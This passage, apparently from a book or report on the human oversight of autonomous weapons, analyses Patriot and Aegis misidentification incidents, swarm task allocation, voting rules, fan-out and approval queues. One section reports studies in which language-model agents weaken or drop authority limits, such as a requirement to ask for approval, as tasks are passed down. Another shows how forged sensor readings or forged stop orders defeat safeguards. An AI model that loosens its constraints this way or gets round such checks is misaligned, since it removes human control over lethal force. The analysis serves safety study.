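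On 22 March 2003 (23 March local time), a Patriot battery shot down a returning Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), which gives the British inquiry's findings, states that the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft began its descent. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

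One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Missing information therefore counted as a reason to attack, which is the mistake described in the previous section.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Montgomery describes Patriot in 2003 as firing unless a person stepped in. But Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that this battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. The British findings fit Scharre's account better, since they state that the crew launched the missile.

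The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

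Later in March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar. Nobody was hurt. Montgomery quotes an anonymous pilot's reaction: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." The public findings do not include the battery's operating mode.

On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had written in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

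After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would take a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found White's jet.

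The official findings were less detailed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the public summary did not explain how. An Army board also recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

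If the same interference affected both batteries, the second battery's agreement was not independent evidence. Automatic fire at ballistic missiles alone is a narrow policy, but it did not protect White, because it covered anything the computer classified as a ballistic missile, whether or not it was one.

The standby arrangement resembled an Aegis ship in Auto-Special with its key turned off, because in both, a step that sounds like preparation can amount to an order to fire. The Aegis crew in the simulator understood this, but the Patriot officer either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

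### What the investigators blamed

The British inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, as the Pentagon reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the policy itself was defective. The contributory factors listed by the British inquiry included the rules of engagement, the classification criteria, and training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system.

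They also listed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls across all the incidents. The main identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery almost alone. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, which crews did not face in Iraq.

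During 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board judged all nine engagements successes or probable successes. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, including the two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were wrong. Yet the two losses amount to only about one per 20,000 sorties. As in the valley example, the two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If Patriots had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two mistakes, only about 2 percent of engagements would have been wrong.

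The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would have helped with the launchers near Karbala, but in the Tornado case an operator already had to approve the shot. Requiring approval does little good if the operator has only the computer's assessment to rely on and has learned to trust it.

### Why supervising automation is hard

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley largely answered that the Army was asking too much of them. People are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods. As they do less, they lose track of the situation and lose some of their skill, so they are slow to take over when something goes wrong. They also learn to stop checking when the system runs for a long time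 without errors.

Automation can require more training, because operators need to understand the system well enough to recognise when it is wrong. Patriot training instead emphasised "rote drills". The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the controls. Hawley considered an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automated.

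Hawley had made many of these arguments in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But similar errors occurred in a large test of new software in 2006, and Hawley's team found that the test unit's training had again been insufficient. In fiscal year 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

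*Army of None* presents Aegis, the obvious comparison, as a success for experienced crews and wary commanders. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of the Ramage, while a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the Tornado case. Aegis crews also use their radar daily at sea and get regular feedback on their performance. But they leave automatic fire off most of the time, so it is hard to tell how much of their better record comes from their training and how much from using less automation.

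On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed aircraft survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". The Navy's public summary does not state which mode Aegis was in, so the incident is evidence that an Aegis crew can misidentify an aircraft, but not that automatic fire caused the shootdown.

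### Iran Air 655

A human gave the order to fire in the deadliest Aegis incident, though people often cite it in arguments about autonomous weapons. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The captain came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter preparing to attack, and ordered the crew to shoot it down. All 290 people on board died.

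Investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft's civilian IFF signal and steady climb. The crew wrongly associated the aircraft with a military signal and misreported its altitude. They also warned it repeatedly by radio and considered the lack of an answer suspicious. USS Sides, a nearby frigate with less advanced radar, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the possible threat, and spent much of that time on the speedboats. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew, under pressure and with that attack in mind, misread a correct display.

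*Army of None* argues that more automation might have helped, since under well-written doctrine the system should not have fired at an aircraft that was sending a civilian signal and flying a commercial route. That is plausible, but doctrine statements can test a track's identity, and a rule that accepted the crew's label of "hostile F-14" without checking the signal would have repeated their mistake. It would have been safer to have the computer warn the crew when their label contradicted its data, and to leave the decision to fire with the captain.

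### How far the record carries over

Most experience with automatic air defence comes from defending a known place against objects coming towards it. An anti-ship missile flying at several times the speed of sound moves in a way that civilian aircraft don't, so its speed and course are strong evidence of what it is. Speed and course are much less useful for telling a parked rocket launcher from a parked lorry, because neither is moving.

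Civilians are also easier to identify in the air than on land. Airliners carry transponders and follow known routes, while a family in a car has no transponder and often cannot know that an armed machine is checking for one. Despite these advantages, air defences have shot down other airliners since Iran Air 655. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of these systems, also examines the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

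Speed is also a weaker argument for automatic fire when a machine searches for targets than when it defends against an attack, because waiting for approval usually risks only losing the target, unless it is a launcher about to fire. US policy partly reflects this difference by exempting many systems that defend ships and bases from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need.

Air defence crews can also limit automatic fire to shorter periods than a searching unit would need. An Aegis crew can switch it on when an attack begins and off when the attack ends, and the key is on board with the launchers. The engagement policy for a group of machines searching a valley must stay active for as long as they may attack without further human approval, which could be hours, and they may be out of radio contact during that time.

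The Patriot record doesn't show that autonomous weapons attacking ground targets would misidentify them at the same rate. Patriot crews in 2003 saw mostly symbols on a radar screen. A modern drone may have a good camera, can circle a vehicle to see it from other angles, and is cheap enough to risk losing while it checks the target. Estimating its error rate would require testing that drone against that kind of target.

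The human problems probably carry over better to autonomous units, because they came from boredom, misplaced trust and confusion about modes, none of which is specific to missile defence. All three may be worse when one person supervises many machines. The danger of using criteria written for somewhere else probably carries over too. Criteria meant for anti-radiation missiles worldwide also fitted a Tornado coming in to land, and a classifier that works well on launchers in a desert may similarly do badly among farm machinery.

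Scharre adds that machines can repeat a mistake on a scale that people rarely do. Thirty soldiers who see an odd-looking tractor will probably not all mistake it for a rocket launcher, but thirty machines with the same classifier and engagement policy might well do so and attack every similar tractor in the area before anyone notices.

The test with the weapons disabled may be the most useful practice to copy from Aegis. Before authorising attacks in the valley, a commander could have unarmed machines fly over it, apply the proposed engagement policy and record every vehicle they would have attacked. People could then check a sample of the recordings. This would replace some of the guesswork about local traffic and false identifications with measurements. However, the enemy might shoot down the machines or move the launchers, and the traffic could be quite different the next morning.

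## How one order is divided among many units

The commander of the thirty machines writes one order, but each machine needs its own instructions, so software divides the order in steps. Each step fills in details that the level above left open, and any of these details can be wrong.

### Four levels

Suppose the thirty machines work in six groups of five. The order then passes through four levels.

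| Level | Input | Decision | Output | Report upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Orders and rules of engagement from higher authority | The purpose, the deployment policy and the engagement policy | One order for all thirty machines | Results, and requests for authority the commander lacks |
| Orchestration software | The order, and the position and condition of every machine | Which group covers which part of the valley | A sector and a list of tasks for each group | Progress, losses and requests for approval |
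| Group | A sector and its tasks | Which member does which task, and whether the members' readings together justify an attack | A task for each machine | Sightings, finished tasks and tasks it cannot finish |
| Single machine | One task and the engagement policy | Its path and speed, and whether each condition holds for the object in view | Movement, and an attack if the policy permits one | Position, battery level, sensor readings and results |

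At 06:00 the orchestration software divides the valley into six sectors and gives the eastern one to a group that must search a wood, a farm and a bridge. The group assigns its machines to these places. The machine sent to the farm finds its own way around a power line and checks any vehicle it detects against the engagement policy. Its reports go back up to the software, which can send other machines if the group loses two.

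Each level of command has to leave the level below some room to decide how to carry out an order. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an example from the US Air Force. When it began testing a swarm of 103 small drones, officials asked for a flight plan for every drone. But the drones worked out their paths in flight, so planners had to learn to specify a "box" of airspace instead.

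Software has to divide the deployment policy among the machines, because it would be wasteful for two of them to search the same barn. But it should copy most of the engagement policy unchanged to every machine, because a hospital, for example, is off limits to all of them.

Limits on the whole force are an exception. If the commander allows at most six attacks in total, and the software copies that limit to each of the six groups, the force is allowed 36. The software could allow each group one attack, but then a group that finds three launchers can destroy only one of them. It could also keep a single count for all the groups, but this works only while every group can reach the computer that keeps the count.

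The levels are functions, and designers can place them in different hardware. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four arrangements:

- Centralised control: one machine receives the command and gives every other machine its task.
- Hierarchical control: several squad leaders receive the command and instruct their own squads.
- Ensemble control: the operator broadcasts one command to all the machines, and each works out its own part.
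- Behavioural control: every machine carries a library of programmed behaviours, and the operator chooses which one to run.

Centralised control makes a group fairly predictable, but an enemy can cripple the group by destroying one machine. Ensemble control has no such weak point and needs less communication, but it makes the group much harder to predict. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, adds that machines in decentralised groups make decisions using local information, without a full picture of the group.

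A centralised group can survive the loss of its leader if another machine takes over by a fixed rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest tail number. But if jamming splits the group, with two machines on one side of a hill and three on the other, each smaller group may appoint its own leader, and both leaders will then work through the same list of tasks.

### Dividing tasks by auction

An auction is a standard way to divide tasks among machines. A central program or one of the machines acts as auctioneer and announces a task. Each machine that can do the task replies with a bid, and the lowest bid wins. In *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024), the bid is the robot's distance from the task.

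Suppose three machines in the eastern group are free. Their bids, in kilometres, are:

| | Wood | Farm | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Machine B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Machine C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the version that *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) analyses, the cheapest remaining pairing of robot and task wins each round. If each machine can take only one task, the auction goes like this:

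1. Machine A wins the wood with a bid of 2.
2. Machine C wins the bridge with a bid of 4.
3. Machine B is the only one left, so it gets the farm at a cost of 7.

The machines fly 13 kilometres in total. If A had taken the farm and B the wood, they would have flown only 10, and the longest flight would have been 4 kilometres instead of 7. The mistake came in the first round, when A was given the wood because it was one kilometre closer than B, which left B with a long flight to the farm.

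A method based on regret avoids this. It compares the best and second-best bids for each task and first assigns the task with the largest gap between them. Here that is the bridge, where the second-best bid is 3 kilometres worse. C takes the bridge, A then takes the farm, B takes the wood, and the total is 10. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review, describes a comparison that included a regret-based method. The auction in that comparison did worse than another method on distance travelled and scalability.

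When each machine gets one task, a computer that knows all the costs can find the best division almost instantly, even for thirty machines. Auctions are still attractive because each machine can work out its own costs and the auctioneer can offer a lost machine's task again. Machines can also bid for bundles of tasks. According to *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), auctioning tasks individually is generally more efficient than auctioning bundles but gives a worse division.

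Jamming is a bigger problem for auctions. In a typical auction without a central auctioneer, each machine has to pass prices to all the others, relaying messages where necessary, and *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) calls the communication requirements demanding. But machines that don't coordinate at all tend to duplicate each other's work. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines a contest between drone swarms, modelled on an exercise for US military academies. The swarms did better when software assigned each drone a different opponent than when each drone went for the nearest one.

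An auction should decide only which machine goes, not whether an attack is permissible. If designers added closeness to a hospital to the bid as a penalty, a short enough flight could outweigh it, and the prohibition would no longer be absolute. The engagement policy must therefore be a separate set of tests that the winning machine still has to pass. The review of robot fleets also mentions a system in which a human supervisor must approve the result of the auction. In an armed force, that supervisor would be approving which machine flies where, not the target.

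### Hierarchical learned control

In hierarchical learned control, the division of work comes from training rather than from rules written by people, as in an auction. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The result is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. Researchers call this function a "policy", but it is very different from a commander's written policy.

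An upper policy periodically picks a task, and lower policies carry it out moment by moment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an unarmed example in which drones provide a communications network. The upper controller assigns each drone to a service zone, charging or exploration, while the lower one sets the drone's movement, altitude and transmitter power at every step.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to simulated dogfights between teams of F-16 and A-4 aircraft armed with cannon. The researchers trained three lower policies for each type of aircraft. They rewarded "engage" for getting behind an enemy, "attack" for destroying it and "defend" for keeping away from it. They trained these policies in one-against-one fights with steadily harder opponents, then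 froze them and trained a "commander" policy in three-against-three fights to choose among them. The commander policy chooses again after at most 15 steps.

Each aircraft consults this commander policy separately, and the policy's input covers only that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest friend. So it does not direct the team as a human commander would. All aircraft of one type use the same policies, so they share any flaws left by training.

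In 1,000 simulated fights at each team size, the two-level system won 90 percent of three-against-three fights and 83 percent of ten-against-ten fights. A system with only one level won none and lost at least 94 percent. The one-level system also lacked the staged training, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from having two levels.

The commander policy earned points for destroying enemies and lost points when its aircraft crashed or an opponent destroyed it. That reward doesn't account for whether an attack is permitted. A force could add a penalty for forbidden attacks during training, but this would only make them rarer, and a large enough reward might still outweigh the penalty. It would be safer to let learned policies propose attacks and have separate software check each one, as Arkin's governor does.

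In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) divide authority among learned models, a rules engine and a validated reference for engineering, aviation and space operations. The models propose actions, the rules engine can refuse them, and the reference, such as a physics simulation, determines the final decision. They have coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This approach works well when a validated reference exists. A physics simulation can confirm that two aircraft will miss each other, but not that a vehicle under a net is a rocket launcher.

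### Guarded swarms

Borghoff and colleagues, who also devised the expiring sensor readings described earlier, put a safety check outside the software in their "guarded swarms" design. The design's coordination layer has three roles. Consultants are programs that interpret sensor readings, supervisors are people who authorise missions, and workers are programs that translate a mission into commands for a particular vehicle. Each vehicle also has analogue circuits between its flight or drive controller and its motors. Any one of these circuits can limit or block a command if the vehicle tilts too far, gets too close to an obstacle or overheats, regardless of what the coordination layer has ordered.

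Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested the design in a simulation with two drones, a ground vehicle and a small aircraft intruding from the sea. The chain from sensor to task runs as follows:

1. Radar and a radio detector both point to a drone within three seconds of each other, which makes the object a candidate target.
2. A camera confirms an object in the air, which makes it a confirmed threat.
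3. A supervisor authorises a response, which creates a mission.
4. Software sends the nearest drone to intercept and the ground vehicle to observe.

The researchers ran 60 trials, 20 each in which the sensors disagreed, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor refused. No mission formed in any of them. With so few trials, the true failure rate for each kind could still be as high as about 16 percent. A script played the supervisor, so the trials tested whether the software waits for permission, not whether a person would give it wisely.

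In another test, the researchers corrupted a worker program so that it steered a drone at a building. At first the safety layer sent its veto to the worker, which ignored it, and the drone hit the building in all ten runs. The researchers then placed a separate gate between the worker and the autopilot, and the drone stopped about six metres short of the building in all ten runs. A veto is therefore of little use if the component it is meant to restrain must also enforce it. But the simulated safety layer was software on the same computer, so only hardware tests can show whether the real circuits would survive a takeover of that computer.

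The circuits also can't detect that a target is wrong, because they measure things like tilt, distance and temperature. They would not stop a stable drone from attacking a school bus. A drone that destroys its target by flying into it would need its proximity guard switched off for the final approach, which is when a mistaken attack would happen. The design's main protection against false evidence is the human supervisor. When the researchers fed in forged radar, radio and camera readings of a nonexistent aircraft, the software confirmed the threat in every run and launched a mission whenever the supervisor approved.

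### Three ways for a group to decide

When several machines observe the same object, the group needs a composition rule to combine their readings into one decision to attack. Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three patterns from the war in Ukraine.

In the first pattern, a small group of drones attacks only when each drone's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli thinks responsibility is relatively easy to trace here because each drone has an explicit, recorded human confirmation. Some small Ukrainian drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war.

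Success can also be judged by the group's results. A large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and its planners accept that many will not. Responsibility then spreads across the whole operation. An investigator cannot tell from one drone's record whether the operation was lawful, so the records have to show how the group behaved.

Alternatively, one leader unit decides and the others follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. An investigator knows to look for the decision in the leader, but anyone who deceives the leader also deceives every follower. The main question is whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

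The advantage of the first pattern seems to come more from the human confirmations than from the agreement. If five drones each pass a numerical threshold with no person involved, the records will contain five readings and no human decision. The second pattern, "enough drones must get through", defines success more than it defines when to attack, and each drone could still need a person's approval for its own target. When tracing responsibility, it therefore helps to ask separately how the machines combine their readings and where a person approves the result.

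Engineers and commanders settle both before launch. Oktenli points out that a commander can't later find a human decision that the design never required. To trace what happened, Oktenli wants the system to record whether its sensors agreed, how probable it judged its conclusion to be, and whether that conclusion kept changing. *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), a design that exists only in simulation and formal models, adds proof that a required number of members agreed, though even a perfect record of agreement doesn't show that they were right.

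### Five machines and one object

Voting can reduce mistakes enormously if the machines make them independently. Suppose five machines look at a civilian lorry, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a launcher. If any one machine can trigger an attack, the lorry is safe only when all five are right:

**1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226, or about 23 percent**

If at least three must agree, the group attacks only when three, four or five machines are wrong together:

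**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent**

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five machines are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. With the same machines and classifier, changing the rule changed the error rate by a factor of almost 200.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the time something misleads all five machines at once. They then agree on the wrong answer, and no voting rule helps. If *P* is the error rate from independent mistakes, the total is:

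**0.02 + 0.98 × P**

The total can never fall below 2 percent, however strict the rule. The last column of the table shows how often each rule would detect a real launcher if each machine independently had a 90 percent chance of recognising it.

| Rule | Wrong attack, independent errors only | Wrong attack, with the shared fault | Real launcher detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one machine | 23% | 24% | Over 99.9% |
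| One chosen leader | 5% | 6.9% | 90% |
| At least three of five | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 59% |

Requiring three of five machines to agree looks like the best rule here. Requiring all five barely reduces wrong attacks further when the machines share a fault, and it misses about four in ten real launchers. But voting uses five machines to examine one vehicle when they could have searched five places.

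If the machines examined all 190 civilian vehicles over a whole morning in the quieter version of the valley, the three-of-five rule would lead to an average of 0.2 wrong attacks without the shared fault and about 4 with it. A commander who assumed that the machines' errors were independent would expect roughly one-eighteenth of the actual harm.

Shared faults are likely when machines use the same classifier or face the same low sun. The same interference may have misled both Patriot batteries near Karbala. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the main shared-fault concern in nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Five cameras viewing the lorry from one side are less useful than a camera, a radar and a second camera with a different classifier on the other side.

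Using different kinds of sensor helps less against an enemy who can tamper with the messages between them. In the guarded-swarms test, forged readings from three kinds of sensor agreed perfectly. Testers can estimate the 5 percent by showing each machine many vehicles. To estimate the 2 percent, they have to show the whole group the same vehicles under the same conditions and count how often the machines fail together. Their tests may not include the conditions an enemy will create.

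### How an order drifts

An order can also change on its way down, because each level interprets what it receives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If each hand-off loses a share *ε* of the original intent, then after *k* hand-offs:

**Share of intent lost = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ**

If each hand-off loses 3 percent of an order's meaning, five hand-offs lose about 14 percent and ten lose about 26 percent. The 3 percent is only an illustration, and real orders do not lose meaning evenly. Losing the instruction "ask me first" could be disastrous, while losing a preferred route may not matter much.

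The limits in an order seem especially likely to weaken or get lost as it is passed down. The evidence comes from language-model agents that pass ordinary computer tasks to each other, so it applies most directly to armed systems that use language models at several levels. *MasDrift* (2026) illustrates a chain in which the goal survives every hand-off, but the limit on the agents' authority weakens, disappears and is finally broken. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) finds that agents repeatedly weaken constraints that an earlier agent had identified correctly. The text may still mention the issue, but the next agent no longer treats it as a prohibition. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and warns that each agent may look compliant when viewed alone.

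Conventional software can drift too, by leaving out a condition. Suppose the commander requires approval for any target within 500 metres of the main road, and the orchestration software passes this on correctly. The eastern group then finds a launcher 900 metres from the road, and its leader orders one machine to attack it. The leader leaves out the approval rule, which is reasonable while the launcher is that far away. But the launcher then drives onto the road, and the machine, following its order, pursues and attacks it without asking for approval.

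*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem called goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, a group that has to find launchers might spend its whole two hours investigating one suspicious barn.

The best protection is probably to send the original engagement policy with every task, in a form that no intermediate level can loosen. Some evidence from language-model agents supports this. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports that a separate channel for constraints restored those lost in summarising, and that referring each agent to the original request reduced unauthorised actions. It also explains that digital signatures are not enough, because they can show only who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The sender may already have left out the condition about the road.

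Another approach is to keep checking the units' behaviour against the original intent. In *UAVGENT* (2026), a language model turns the user's instruction into target positions for the drones and a stored summary of the intent. A supervising model repeatedly compares the drones' positions with the summary and corrects any that have strayed. If the summary is wrong, the supervising model will enforce the mistake.

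Human chains of command have the same difficulty. In an experiment with four US Army battalions, company commanders responded to unexpected events using their battalion commander's written intent. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases. Armies try to catch misunderstandings with a back brief, in which subordinates explain an order back to the person who gave it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robot vehicle giving a back brief before it evacuates an injured soldier, confirming its mission, route and main constraints.

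When an order passes through several levels, the back brief has to come from the lowest one. If only the orchestration software restates the order, the commander can't see what the group leaders later left out. Each of the thirty machines could instead send back the conditions it has stored, and a simple program could compare them with the original order and report any difference.

### Conflicting orders

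Even accurate orders can conflict. Suppose the commander changes the weapons control status from free to tight at 07:00, but jamming stops the message from reaching two of the six groups. Those two groups may still attack vehicles that the other four must spare. Orders can also conflict when two levels of command can direct the same machine. For example, a group leader might send it to the farm while the orchestration software sends it to the bridge.

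In the guarded-swarms simulation, a software fault sent both drones after the same target, and they collided. While an authorisation remained valid, the software issued a new mission each time the sensors reconfirmed the threat. Each mission had a new identifier, so the program that assigned tasks treated it as a new job and gave it to the nearest drone, which kept changing as the intruder moved. The safety layer was active, but each drone had only one narrow, forward-facing distance sensor, which did not detect the other drone. The researchers fixed the fault by making the program assign each target only once. With armed drones, the same fault could result in two attacks from a single approval.

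Designers can prevent some conflicts by making the system reject impossible orders. Ameri and colleagues' voice-command system, for example, rejects an order to land if the drone is not flying. But the farm and the bridge are both possible destinations, so the machine needs a rule for choosing between them based on which source outranks the other and which order is newer.

The rule for the use of force is simpler: when orders conflict, the stricter one applies. A machine that holds both "free" and "tight" should act on "tight" until someone with authority resolves the conflict, and an order to stop should override an order to attack. But an enemy who can forge a stop order can then keep the whole force from attacking. The guarded-swarms tests revealed a similar weakness, in which stalling the safety layer's clock made the layer veto every command and ground a healthy vehicle. Machines therefore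 need a reliable way to check who sent a stop order, and the commander needs a reliable way to send a new order to attack.

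## How many units one person can supervise

Software can divide one order among thirty or three hundred machines, but any approval or veto in the engagement policy still takes a person's attention, which doesn't increase with the number of machines. How many machines one person can supervise depends mostly on the job. Drawing on experience as a US Air Force test pilot, Search (2026) writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that someone landing a drone with a joystick can fly one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas can handle "potentially hundreds".

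### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any of them. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long the person can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

**Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Suppose a search drone works well for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. The supervisor can help eight other drones during those 120 seconds, so the fan-out is 9.

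In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich reach this result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which here is 15 seconds in every 135, or one-ninth. They also warn that neglect time is easy to inflate. A slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead use a robot's activity time, which is how long it keeps working after an instruction. The difference matters for armed machines. A drone may be able to search for two hours unaided, but if its commander wants someone to check on it every five minutes, its neglect time is five minutes.

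*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the formula as an upper limit and extends it to mixed teams. A team passes its test if the supervisor can leave each robot alone for long enough to help all the others. If one member of the team is a ground robot that also takes 15 seconds to help but needs help every 60 seconds, the test allows only five machines in total. This limit is a little too low, because a supervisor who helped the ground robot twice as often as each drone could manage eight machines.

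The version that Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, proposed adds waiting time:

**Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

A machine may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If waiting and regaining awareness add 15 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from 9 to 5.

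Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Failure to notice a problem caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Counting all the waiting cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was 36 percent even when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

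More help did not always improve performance. One version of the software warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems, and they could not effectively control even four drones. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about this design, but a display meant to help could plausibly fail this way.

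Even these corrected figures may be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common models and found that both overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Perkins and colleagues point out that neglect time does not distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. A supervisor who believes that the 120-second drones need help every 60 seconds will check them too often and handle only five. One who believes they can last 240 seconds will leave them in trouble for two minutes at a time.

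### When approvals queue up

Fan-out works best when machines need attention at regular intervals. Requests to approve an attack are more likely to arrive in bunches, so they are better treated as a queue waiting for one operator. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes this approach for a simulation in which one operator supervises a mixed team of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines.

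Suppose sixty machines each ask for approval once every 20 minutes. That makes three requests a minute. If the reviewer spends an average of 12 seconds on each, reviewing takes up 36 seconds of every minute, or 60 percent of the reviewer's time. In the simplest model, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length:

**Average time to an answer = average review time / (1 − share of time busy)**

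So a machine waits 12 / 0.4 = 30 seconds on average for its answer. The table shows what happens if the reviewer takes more care.

| Average review | Reviewer busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 60% | 30 seconds |
| 14 seconds | 70% | 47 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 18 seconds | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 19 seconds | 95% | Over 6 minutes |
| 20 seconds or more | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

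Spending six more seconds on each request makes the answers take six times as long. The reviewer would probably struggle before that, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

At 30 seconds per review, the reviewer answers two requests a minute while three arrive, so the queue grows by one request a minute. After half an hour, about thirty requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. If sightings expire after ten minutes, every request from then on is out of date when the reviewer gets to it.

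A second reviewer would fix this. Two people who share the queue and take 30 seconds per request would answer in about 69 seconds on average. But armed forces want autonomous machines partly because they are short of people, so they will be tempted to tell the one reviewer to hurry, or to have the machines send fewer requests.

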